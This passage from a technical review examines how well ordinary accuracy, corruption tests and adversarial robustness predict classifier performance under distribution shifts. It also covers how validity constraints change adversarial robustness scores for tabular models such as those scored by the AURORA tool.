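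Older theory gave no reason to expect a line. It limits the difference between a model's two accuracies to some distance between the two data distributions, so if that distance is 0.2, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy could score anything from 60% to 100%. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model that does produce a line. The inputs have d coordinates. One class lies around a centre μ and the other around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If θ is the unit vector at right angles to that boundary, the accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies the centre by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new accuracy satisfies

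Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, θ·Δ is typically about 0.02 in size. All linear classifiers therefore fall close to one line, with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy will get about 82% under the shift.

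The formula also shows what could break the pattern. An attacker can choose Δ to point directly against θ, which makes θ·Δ equal to −1 instead of about 0.02. Extra training data that resemble the shift can give a model a θ suited to that shift. If the spread grows more in some directions than others, the slope varies between classifiers.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues report Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 as one of the exceptions, with an R² of only 0.44. This noise is equally strong in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory would suggest. They also found that accuracy under each corruption followed a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10,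 but did not explain why.

The medical dataset Camelyon17 is a more worrying exception. Models had to decide whether small images of breast tissue contained a tumour, and the shifted images came from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital, so ordinary accuracy would be almost no help to a hospital choosing among them. The variation remained large when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, and heavily altering the training images reduced the variation without removing it.

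The relation was also weaker for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Miller and colleagues count this among their linear trends, but R² was 0.881 for 66 models pretrained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch. The trend was even less regular with a different split of the photographs into training and test sets.

Higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy under shift. Damien Teney and colleagues (2023) reported such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. An invented example shows how this can happen. A tissue image contains two clues: the shape of the cells and the colour of the stain. At the first hospital, each clue averages +1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. At the second hospital, the colour clue is reversed. Three models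 add the clues together but give colour a different weight:

| Weight on colour (shape = 1) | Accuracy at first hospital (%) | Accuracy at second hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 50.0 |

The best model at the first hospital is no better than chance at the second. If all the models in a study instead gave colour a weight of 0.5 and differed only in how precisely they measured the two clues, the more precise models would do better at both hospitals, and the study would find the usual rising line. The relation therefore depends on which models the researchers include as well as on the shift. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could have missed inverse relations because of the models they included.

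Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Amartya Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift negative. A network can fit wrong labels by using features unrelated to the class. These features may do little harm on ordinary test images but much more once a shift changes them.

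### Models that learned from other data

Most of the models in the table above learned only from their own task's training set. Developers now commonly start from a network already trained on a much larger collection, which can change the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch when they were trained further on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, but not when they were trained further on wildlife photographs. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training were also off the line, and their accuracies on the original and re-collected images were closer together than those of models on the line.

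Models like CLIP make effective robustness harder to interpret. CLIP did not learn from the ImageNet training set in the usual way, so its ImageNet accuracy isn't the in-distribution accuracy that the trend requires. If CLIP lies above a line fitted to ImageNet models, that may be because ImageNet is also out of distribution for CLIP. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* by predicting accuracy under shift from several ordinary test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models. With this method, CLIP's apparent advantage shrinks.

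Pretraining can also leave a model far less accurate under shift than its competitors. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained a new final layer to make CLIP recognise handwritten digits. CLIP did as well on clean digits as a network trained on digits from scratch, but at the mildest of ten levels of noise, a CLIP network with the ResNet-50 design was already more than 40 points behind. They suspect that such noise was very rare in CLIP's training images. On rotated digits, which are probably more familiar to CLIP, the pretrained models were only slightly worse when the rotation was mild or moderate, and much better when it was strong.

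### Newer tests on ImageNet

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 ResNet-50 networks. Each had learned to represent images by a different method that used no labels, and then received a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was also 0.99 for a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, but that version uses the original images, so its inputs are not shifted. The correlation was only about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, which means ordinary accuracy accounts for roughly a third of the variation between models (R² of about 0.36).

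The published ranks also show what happens among the seven best models, whose ordinary accuracies lie between 72.8% and 75.1%:

| Test set | All 12 models: pairs in the same order | τ | Best seven: pairs in the same order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 59 of 66 | 0.79 | 17 of 21 | 0.62 |
| Renditions | 48 of 66 | 0.45 | 9 of 21 | −0.14 |
| Sketches | 49 of 66 | 0.48 | 9 of 21 | −0.14 |
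| ImageNet-A | 53 of 66 | 0.61 | 12 of 21 | 0.14 |

On renditions and sketches, more of the top pairs reverse order than keep it. DINO has the highest ordinary accuracy, at 75.1%, but recognises only 19.2% of the sketches. MoCo is 0.7 points behind on ordinary images and recognises 26.1% of the sketches, 4.5 points more than any other model. The ImageNet-A results deserve less weight because all 12 models score between 1.1% and 3.3%.

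The 12 models' ordinary accuracies range only from 66.5% to 75.1%, and a narrow range usually weakens a correlation. But the same models have a correlation of 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, so the kind of shift must explain much of the difference between that figure and the low correlations. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process, whereas a sketch removes the colour and texture that a network may depend on.

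Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied models with an even narrower range of ordinary accuracy in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They evaluated 3,000 transformer designs, in three groups of 1,000, on eight shifted datasets. Within each group, the gap between the best and worst ordinary accuracy averaged 1.39 points. Under shift, the gap averaged 3.80 points and reached 11.85. The designs with the best ordinary accuracy for their size were generally not the best under shift. Ordinary accuracy predicted the designs' ranking most reliably on ImageNet-P, the mildest of the eight shifts.

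With so many models, chance alone can produce a wide gap between best and worst. ImageNet-D, one of the eight datasets, has about 4,800 images. If 1,000 equally good models each classified a fifth of them correctly, with independent errors, the best would still finish nearly four points ahead of the worst. The actual gaps on this dataset were between 8.0 and 9.8 points, so chance cannot explain all of the spread. A more serious limitation is that Ho and colleagues cut the 3,000 designs out of three large trained networks instead of training each one separately, so the designs share those networks' weights. Their results are good evidence that closely matched variants can behave differently under shift, but weak evidence about a pool of models with a wide range of accuracies.

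*CNS-Bench* offers some evidence that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. Larger versions of the transformer DeiT3 tended to be more accurate under shift, but this advantage disappeared when Dünkel and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy, and the remaining relation with size was slightly negative (a partial correlation of −0.358). However, among 16 models trained on ImageNet, one extra point of ordinary accuracy went with anything from about 0.5 to 2.5 extra points under shift, depending on the shift.

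### Mild and severe versions of the same shift

A score also depends on how severe the shift is. Researchers can't easily photograph the same street in light, moderate and heavy snow, so Dünkel and colleagues generated their images. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small, adjustable add-on to an image generator. Raising its setting adds more snow, fog or cartoon style while leaving the object's shape mostly intact. After they removed images that no longer showed the right object, the benchmark had about 32,000 images at each of six settings.

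Averaged over all shifts, two of the models change places as the severity grows:

| Severity | Accuracy of ConvNeXt-B (%) | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 87 |
| 1 | 92 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 89 | 86 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 79 | 82 |

ConvNeXt-B has the higher average accuracy over the six settings, 89% to 86%, and the better mCE, but CLIP has a much lower relative error, 0.228 to 0.686. The better choice depends on whether the owner expects shifts milder or stronger than level 2, which none of these scores shows. The average also depends on the highest shift level tested, much as the area under a robustness curve depends on the largest perturbation budget.

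The comparison may favour CLIP, because Dünkel and colleagues used another CLIP model to help decide which generated images still showed the right object. Images that CLIP could not recognise were therefore more likely to be excluded. But rankings also changed with the severity of the shift among models outside the CLIP family. As images became more like paintings, a standard transformer went from best to worst among the architectures compared. Dünkel and colleagues found similar changes when they lowered the contrast of real ImageNet photographs.

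They also record each image's failure point, the lowest severity at which the model gets it wrong, which is the counterpart of Δ, the smallest successful perturbation in an attack. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but many occurred together around level 1.5 under the cartoon shift, possibly because the networks began to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class. Average accuracy could be the same in both cases, but an owner who knows about a sudden drop can try to avoid using the model on images shifted that far.

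Li, Hong and colleagues found large changes between neighbouring levels of a single shift. They trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy handwritten digits, and tested them at ten levels of noise. CAD and Mixup are two training methods meant to help under distribution shift. For each method, the table shows the average accuracy of the three networks, out of 20, that did best at level 4:

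| Noise level | CAD (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.1 ± 1.0 | 93.2 ± 0.4 |
| 5 | 78.7 ± 3.1 | 84.1 ± 2.3 |
| 6 | 58.6 ± 4.0 | 69.2 ± 1.9 |

CAD's lead at level 4 is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of a true reversal. It is stronger evidence that two methods can look equally good at one level and differ by more than ten points two levels later. Larger networks showed the same pattern. With ResNet-50, ordinary training and a method called spectral decoupling reached 97.4% and 97.8% at level 4, but 54.8% and 76.5% at level 6.

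Visualisations of which parts of the images the networks used suggest a reason. Li, Hong and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained network with a CAD network, both highly accurate on clean digits. The ordinary network relied on small local details, which noise soon destroys, while the CAD network relied more on the digit's overall shape. Accuracy tests don't reveal this difference until the noise is strong enough to hide the details.

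Testing only at the highest severity is not enough, because a model that copes with a strong shift can fail under a mild one. Li, Hong and colleagues trained networks on clean images together with strongly shifted ones. For noisy digits, this also improved accuracy at all the milder noise levels. For rotated digits, it sometimes led to lower accuracy under slight rotation than training on upright digits alone. For CIFAR-10 photographs altered to look poorly lit, adding the darkest images to the training set reduced accuracy under mild darkening and even on the original photographs.

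## Does withstanding attacks or corruptions predict withstanding natural shifts?

A single score can cover attacks, corruptions and natural shifts only if models that withstand one tend to withstand the others. Natural shifts are the most expensive to test because somebody has to collect and label new images, so a synthetic test that could predict robustness to them would be very useful. Taori and colleagues used their testbed to look for such a test.

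They sort their models into 78 standard ImageNet networks, 86 with some defence against attacks or corruptions, and 30 trained on much more data. These groups add up to 194, although the paper gives the total as 204. Four of the seven natural test sets are dataset shifts, in which the images come from a different source: the re-collected ImageNet-V2, household objects in ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Two more, the consistency shifts, use the same videos but score a model by its worst answer among neighbouring frames. The seventh is ImageNet-A.

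For the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, under synthetic and natural changes. The table gives the correlations for the dataset shifts:

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
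| YouTube-BB frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The two highest correlations are between robustness to corruptions and robustness on video frames. Even a correlation of 0.61 means robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 37% of the variation in robustness to the natural shift. Video frames are often blurred or heavily compressed, which may explain the link, but Taori and colleagues leave the question open. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on YouTube-BB by 6.3 points, but the other natural shifts did not show consistent gains.

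The values for ImageNet-V2 are low partly because there was little to predict. Ordinary accuracy already explains almost all the variation between standard models on this dataset. Among the more accurate models, the best effective robustness was about two points, only about twice the sampling error.

Low correlations in effective robustness also don't mean that a corruption test ranks models badly. Suppose ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a pool of models. Accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under a natural shift both move point for point with ordinary accuracy, plus independent variations with standard deviations of 5 points and 1 point respectively. The two shifted accuracies then have a correlation of 0.89, although the correlation in effective robustness is zero. But ordinary accuracy, which the owner already knows, has a correlation of 0.995 with accuracy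 under the natural shift, and the corruption test doesn't improve that prediction because its extra variation is independent.

Attack resistance was more informative about small natural changes. On the consistency shifts, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points for ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 for YouTube-BB. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly. However, adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet-Vid and 0.7 points less accurate on YouTube-BB than the same network without the defence. For accuracy on the videos alone, the undefended network would usually have been the better choice.

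The result was more favourable on artistic renditions, where one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. Adversarial training can therefore help with a natural shift, but the average score under attack doesn't show which shifts the training will help with.

Some individual corruptions, including blur and brightness changes, predicted robustness to dataset shifts better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on those two corruptions had little effective robustness to dataset shifts. A test can therefore stop being a useful predictor once developers train for it.

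### Choosing better corruptions

The average in Taori and colleagues' test depends on which corruptions it includes. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that a better selection predicts natural shifts better. They started with 40 corruptions and measured the overlap between pairs, meaning how much training on one helped a network with the other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories, five of which correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions.

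The categories also matter for models trained in other ways, so robustness to corruptions is several properties rather than one. Across 21 networks, accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category, but only 0.10 when they came from different categories.

Laugros and colleagues generated thousands of random selections and compared them with five natural test sets. Three parameters affected how well a selection predicted losses under natural shifts:

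- **Number of categories.** With six corruptions in total, the mean correlation was 0.668 for two categories, 0.694 for three and 0.716 for all six.
- **Balance.** With 12 corruptions from all six categories, it was 0.740 when each category had two, and fell to 0.680 in the most uneven selections.
- **Size.** With all six categories equally represented, it rose from 0.716 with one corruption each to 0.748 with three.

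The next table compares the largest balanced selections, which have 18 corruptions, with two older benchmarks by Hendrycks and Dietterich:

| Natural test set | Balanced selections | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| Renditions | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| Sketches | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
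| Mean | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The improvement is modest and comes from renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A. The older benchmarks predict robustness better on ImageNet-V2 and slightly better on ObjectNet. Variety seems to matter more than the number of corruptions, since six corruptions from six categories have a higher mean correlation than the 15 in ImageNet-C.

These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the loss of accuracy under each shift, without subtracting the loss that ordinary accuracy would predict. They say their models have comparable ordinary accuracies, but the pool runs from ResNet-18 to much larger networks trained on extra data, so differences in ordinary accuracy could explain part of the correlation. The study is good evidence that some corruption tests predict robustness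 to natural shifts better than others, but it doesn't show that the best ones add much to what ordinary accuracy already predicts.

### What attack resistance guarantees

If no perturbation shorter than Δ changes a prediction, no random noise shorter than Δ can change it. On its own, this guarantee can cover only very faint noise. The plain CIFAR-10 network in the CLEVER experiments withstood attacks up to an average ℓ2 distance of at most 0.195. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of the 3,072 colour values has an ℓ2 length of about 55σ. The noise stays within 0.195 only if σ is below 0.0035, which is less than one step on the 255-step colour scale.

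Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a stronger result for classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. A random direction in D dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary, so noise has to go much further before it crosses. Up to a constant factor,

distance in a random direction ≈ √D · Δ.

For the CIFAR-10 network, this gives a distance of about 11, or noise of roughly 50 colour steps in each value. Doubling Δ doubles the noise the network can withstand, so a score for attack resistance also contains information about resistance to random noise.

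It contains no such information about a new background or viewpoint, because these changes can be much larger than the usual budget and, unlike random noise, can favour a particular class. A new background might change half of an ImageNet input's roughly 150,000 colour values by 0.2 each, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 55, or 18 times the usual budget of 3.0. Boats usually appear on water and cars on roads, so putting a boat on a road can move the image towards the class "car".

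In principle, an attack could search over all plausible backgrounds, and resistance to it would bound the damage from any of them. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that even for most common corruptions, nobody has a mathematical description of the plausible changes. They suggest that the mismatch between ℓp distances and natural changes may explain why attack training does little for some natural shifts.

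Practical evidence for a link goes somewhat beyond the noise bound. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks tend to lose less accuracy under common corruptions and depend less on texture. They add that networks trained against large perturbations still perform poorly on corruption benchmarks, while training against weaker attacks can help.

### A test of independence

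Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether robustness to attacks carries over to common perturbations, and the reverse. They trained ResNet-18 networks to classify ImageNet photographs of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One network's training also included ten common perturbations, and other networks' training included attacks. They scored each network by its accuracy ratio, the share of its ordinary accuracy that remains when the images are perturbed or attacked.

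Training a network on the common perturbations raised its average ratio on them from 0.85 to 0.97 but did not protect it against attacks. Under white-box projected gradient descent, its ratio was 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network and 0.42 for a network trained on that attack.

In the other direction, attack training left the average over the ten common perturbations unchanged. The individual results moved a great deal:

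| Perturbation | Standard network | Attack-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

I think the table shows that attack training improved resistance to noise and blur but reduced resistance to changes in contrast, brightness and position, and that these effects happened to cancel out in the average. Laugros and colleagues instead conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

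A different selection of perturbations would have changed the result. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no translations or rotations. If noise counted three times, blur four times, and contrast and brightness once each, the attack-trained network would score 0.91 and the standard network 0.82. Someone could therefore use the same two networks to argue either that attack training helps with corruptions or that it makes no difference.

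### How attack training can encourage shortcuts

Adversarial training can also make a model worse under a natural shift. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) traces this to spurious features such as the water behind a duck, which correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it. The duck's shape is a core feature, which remains useful when the background changes.

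Their theory concerns a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If θ is the list of weights, an attacker with an ℓp budget of ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For normally distributed data, the average squared error under attack is

L = (1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖q)²,

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack. Adversarial training therefore has to keep both the ordinary error and the size of the weights small.

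Spreading the weight over more features can make ‖θ‖q smaller. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature almost always have the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of 0.5 on each, and its ordinary predictions will be nearly identical. The attacker's largest effect differs:

| Attack norm | All weight on the core feature | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
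| ℓ1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attacker has to divide the budget between the two features, so using the spurious one makes the model harder to attack. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight between them helps only if the spurious feature has larger values. If they are three times as large, for example, the model needs a weight of only 0.17 on that feature, and the attacker's effect falls to 0.67ε. Whenever the model uses the spurious feature, it becomes less accurate when a shift breaks the connection between that feature and the label.

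Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five limits on perturbation size for each attack type. The adversarially trained networks retained about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as standard networks on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions keep the original background, but a smaller share on ObjectNet, where household objects appear in unusual places and positions.

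This comparison adjusts only roughly for ordinary accuracy, because the share of accuracy that a model retains can fall with ordinary accuracy even among standard networks. In this study, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 75.8% accuracy and one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 had 62.8%. The straight-line trend for ImageNet-V2 predicts that models with those accuracies would retain 84% and 79%, even if they used backgrounds in the same way. Taori and colleagues did adjust for the usual trend, and the correlation of −0.26 they found between robustness to attacks and robustness on ObjectNet points in the same direction but is weak. The ImageNet-C result covers only noise, blur and digital corruptions, and leaves out the weather group, which includes fog and brightness.

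Tests that change only the background give better evidence. ImageNet-9 places objects on backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than standard networks did. For ResNet-50, the relative loss was 9.7% with standard training and 18.9% with the largest ℓ2 budget.

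The results were similar on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures. In 95% of its training images, land birds appear on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer for each network and compared its accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger in all ten ℓ2-trained networks, and in six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones, than in the standard network. The theory would suggest this difference between the norms.

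A shortcut can even raise the robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. A model that depended more on the tint would therefore get a higher robust accuracy on these images, although the model would be more likely to fail once the tint changed.

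The trade-off is not inevitable. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on clean data with one core and one spurious feature, used it to create adversarial perturbations, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the link between the spurious feature and the label was only moderately strong, ℓ∞ perturbations made the second classifier more accurate on data without that link. The gain remained under a very strong link if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one did.

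This might explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks in the earlier study depended less on backgrounds than standard ones, a result the 2022 theory couldn't account for. However, Wang and colleagues tested their result on artificial data drawn from normal distributions. In photographs, core and spurious features are rarely so separate, and a network's owner usually doesn't know how strongly they are correlated.

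### Pretrained models

The models in Taori and colleagues' testbed date from 2020 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet. Newer studies start from pretrained networks, but only partly confirm or revise the earlier findings.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six image tasks, using adversarial training under ℓ∞. It measured accuracy on ordinary images, under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and under common corruptions, producing 7,200 results. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best overall. The paper cites both the weak correlations reported in 2020 and the better-chosen corruptions of 2021. It uses a wide range of perturbations to narrow the gap between synthetic tests and real conditions, but they are all synthetic, so the results can't show how much of the gap remains. The networks also have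 at most about 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) does include natural shifts. It compares controlled datasets, where the researchers set the shift, with real-world ones that contain several shifts at once:

| Network | Controlled, from scratch (%) | Controlled, pretrained (%) | Real-world, from scratch (%) | Real-world, pretrained (%) |
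|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |

Pretraining helped on both controlled and real-world data, but the gain was larger on controlled data. ResNet-18 gained 19 points on controlled data and 8 on real-world data. In the same paper, large foundation models, which learn from very broad data, did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones. Spurious correlations were also harder for models than the other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together. This agrees with the earlier evidence from backgrounds, but neither 2025 study repeats Taori and colleagues' correlation analysis on large pretrained models.

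## What changes when the data are tables?

Banks, hospitals and network operators keep much of their data in tables, where each row describes one loan, patient or connection and each column holds one feature. Ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, CatBoost and random forests, are common alternatives to neural networks for these data. A decision tree sorts rows using a series of tests on single columns, and an ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. An attack designed for photographs can produce a row that could never exist, which distorts adversarial robustness scores. Rows also often lack information that helps determine the label, which makes accuracy in a new setting harder to predict.

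### Why image norms fail

An ℓp norm combines changes to different features as if they were all measured in the same units. That is reasonable for colour values, which share one scale, but a loan application mixes dollars, years and counts. Testers therefore rescale the columns, and the scale they choose determines how far an attacker may change each feature. If incomes have a standard deviation of $60,000, a budget of 0.3 standard deviations lets an attacker misstate income by $18,000. If the tester instead maps the lowest income to 0 and the highest to 1, and the highest is $10 million, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of about $3 million.

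Categories cause a different problem. Software usually stores home ownership as several columns of zeros and ones (one-hot encoding), with renting as (1, 0, 0), owning as (0, 1, 0) and having a mortgage as (0, 0, 1). Moving from renting to owning changes two columns by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.41. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on these columns therefore rules out every real change of category, but it allows a renter's entry to become (0.7, 0.3, 0), which matches no real applicant.

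For images, researchers use a small norm as a proxy for a change that people won't notice. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *TabularBench* that researchers have proposed several measures of how noticeable a change to a table row is, but haven't tested them against human judgement. *TabularBench* uses ℓ2 because no other measure has better support.

### Which rows are possible?

A validity constraint is a rule that a table row must obey to be possible. Take a row for a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year. Its monthly instalment follows from other columns:

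instalment = amount · m / (1 − (1 + m)^(−n)),

where m is the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. Here it comes to $332. An attacker who changes the term to 60 months also has to change the instalment to $222, or the row contradicts itself. The number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and exactly one home-ownership column must be active. Some columns are out of the attacker's reach altogether. In the loan data that Simonetto and colleagues use, the lender controls 19 features, and a lender may also calculate further columns that the applicant doesn't know about.

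In network traffic, a botnet operator can open more connections but can't take back those already made, and no packet in the data may exceed 1,500 bytes. The botnet dataset in TabularBench has 756 features and 360 constraints. Some constraints in TabularBench's phishing dataset are if-then rules, such as "if a web address contains 'http', it also contains a slash".

If Ω is the set of valid rows, the smallest perturbation that a real attacker could use is

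Δ_Ω(x) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r is in Ω.

The constraints can only rule out attacks, so Δ_Ω is never smaller than the ordinary Δ. This means a model is at least as robust against valid attacks as against unrestricted ones.

A test that counts every changed prediction, including those on impossible rows, makes the model look weaker than it is. If the test instead runs an attack that ignores the constraints and then discards the invalid rows, the model can look far stronger than it is, because an attacker who knows the constraints may find a valid change to the same row. The most informative test searches among valid rows from the start, although it can still miss some successful attacks.

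### One detector, four scores

AURORA, the tool presented in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, shows how much this matters. It condenses three percentages into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (adjusted attack success + adjusted misclassification + deterioration) / 3.

Attack success is the share of attempts that produce the label the attacker wanted. Misclassification is the share of predictions that change to any other label. Deterioration is the accuracy lost as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a fall from 99.3% to 11.3% is a deterioration of 88.62%.

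The adjustment multiplies each of the first two percentages by a weight that shrinks when attacked rows lie far from the originals. AURORA measures distance D by combining the straight-line distance for rescaled numbers with the number of changed category columns. The threshold T allows 2 for every categorical feature, enough to switch each of them once, plus the absolute medians of the numerical features. Broken rules can add a penalty to the distance. With x = D − T, the weight is:

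| Excess distance | Weight |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 0 < x ≤ T | 1 − 0.9x/T |
| x > T | T / (20(x − T/2)) |

The paper tests a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions with 99.74% accuracy. It uses HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, which see only the model's predicted labels, and ZOO, which estimates slopes by querying the model. In the constrained tests, AURORA repairs each row after these attacks finish, by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the largest value in each category. The constrained set also includes A2PM, an attack made for tables. The detector gets four different scores:

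| Attacks | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained | 83 | 73 |

The worst-case score uses the highest value that any attack reached for each of the three percentages. Under constrained attacks, all three values come from A2PM, and the score is 100 − (84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62)/3 ≈ 13. Under unconstrained attacks, it is 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07)/3 ≈ 73.

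The unconstrained attacks often succeeded. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions, and its targeted version produced the intended label every time. But it produced rows with impossible values, such as 247,739 in a column that should hold only 0 or 1. The typical distance was 147.22 and the threshold was about 4.03, which gives a weight of about 0.0014 and reduces 81.8% to 0.12%. Without this weighting, the worst-case score would be 100 − (100 + 81.8 + 81.07)/3 ≈ 12.

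Discounting the absurd rows is correct because they pose no threat. But the resulting 73 is not evidence of robustness, since A2PM took only a fraction of a second to find valid rows that fooled the same detector. The paper says the unconstrained score is not an absolute evaluation, and uses it to illustrate "how a user may misjudge a model as robust when testing it wrongly".

The formula makes this misjudgement easy because the discount doesn't apply to deterioration. When invalid rows reduce the other two percentages to nearly zero, the score can't fall below about 67, even if the model misclassifies every attacked row. AURORA labels scores from 61 to 80 "robust", so a detector with no accuracy left under attack could receive that label if the attacks were unrealistic enough.

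Part of the difference between 13 and 73 comes from the choice of attacks rather than the constraints, because only the constrained set includes A2PM. Without A2PM, the constrained worst case would be 55.5. Repairing a row after an attack can also undo the attack. For the untargeted Boundary Attack, misclassification was 68.8% without constraints and 9.4% after repairs. The paper suggests enforcing validity at every step of the search instead, which could lower the constrained scores further.

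AURORA's rules also let some impossible rows through. They check each category separately, so they would accept a UDP connection that ends in a reset, which exists in TCP but not in UDP. The paper leaves dependencies between features to future work.

The case study uses only one model, four features and 1,000 rows from one dataset, so it is better evidence about how such a score can behave than about CatBoost models in general. One table entry also appears to be wrong, though the error hardly affects the scores. The adjusted misclassification rate for the constrained Boundary Attack is listed as 10.2%, but the raw rate is 9.4% and the adjustment can only lower it. The paper also reports 94 changed predictions in 1,000, which supports the raw rate.

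### Rankings under constraints

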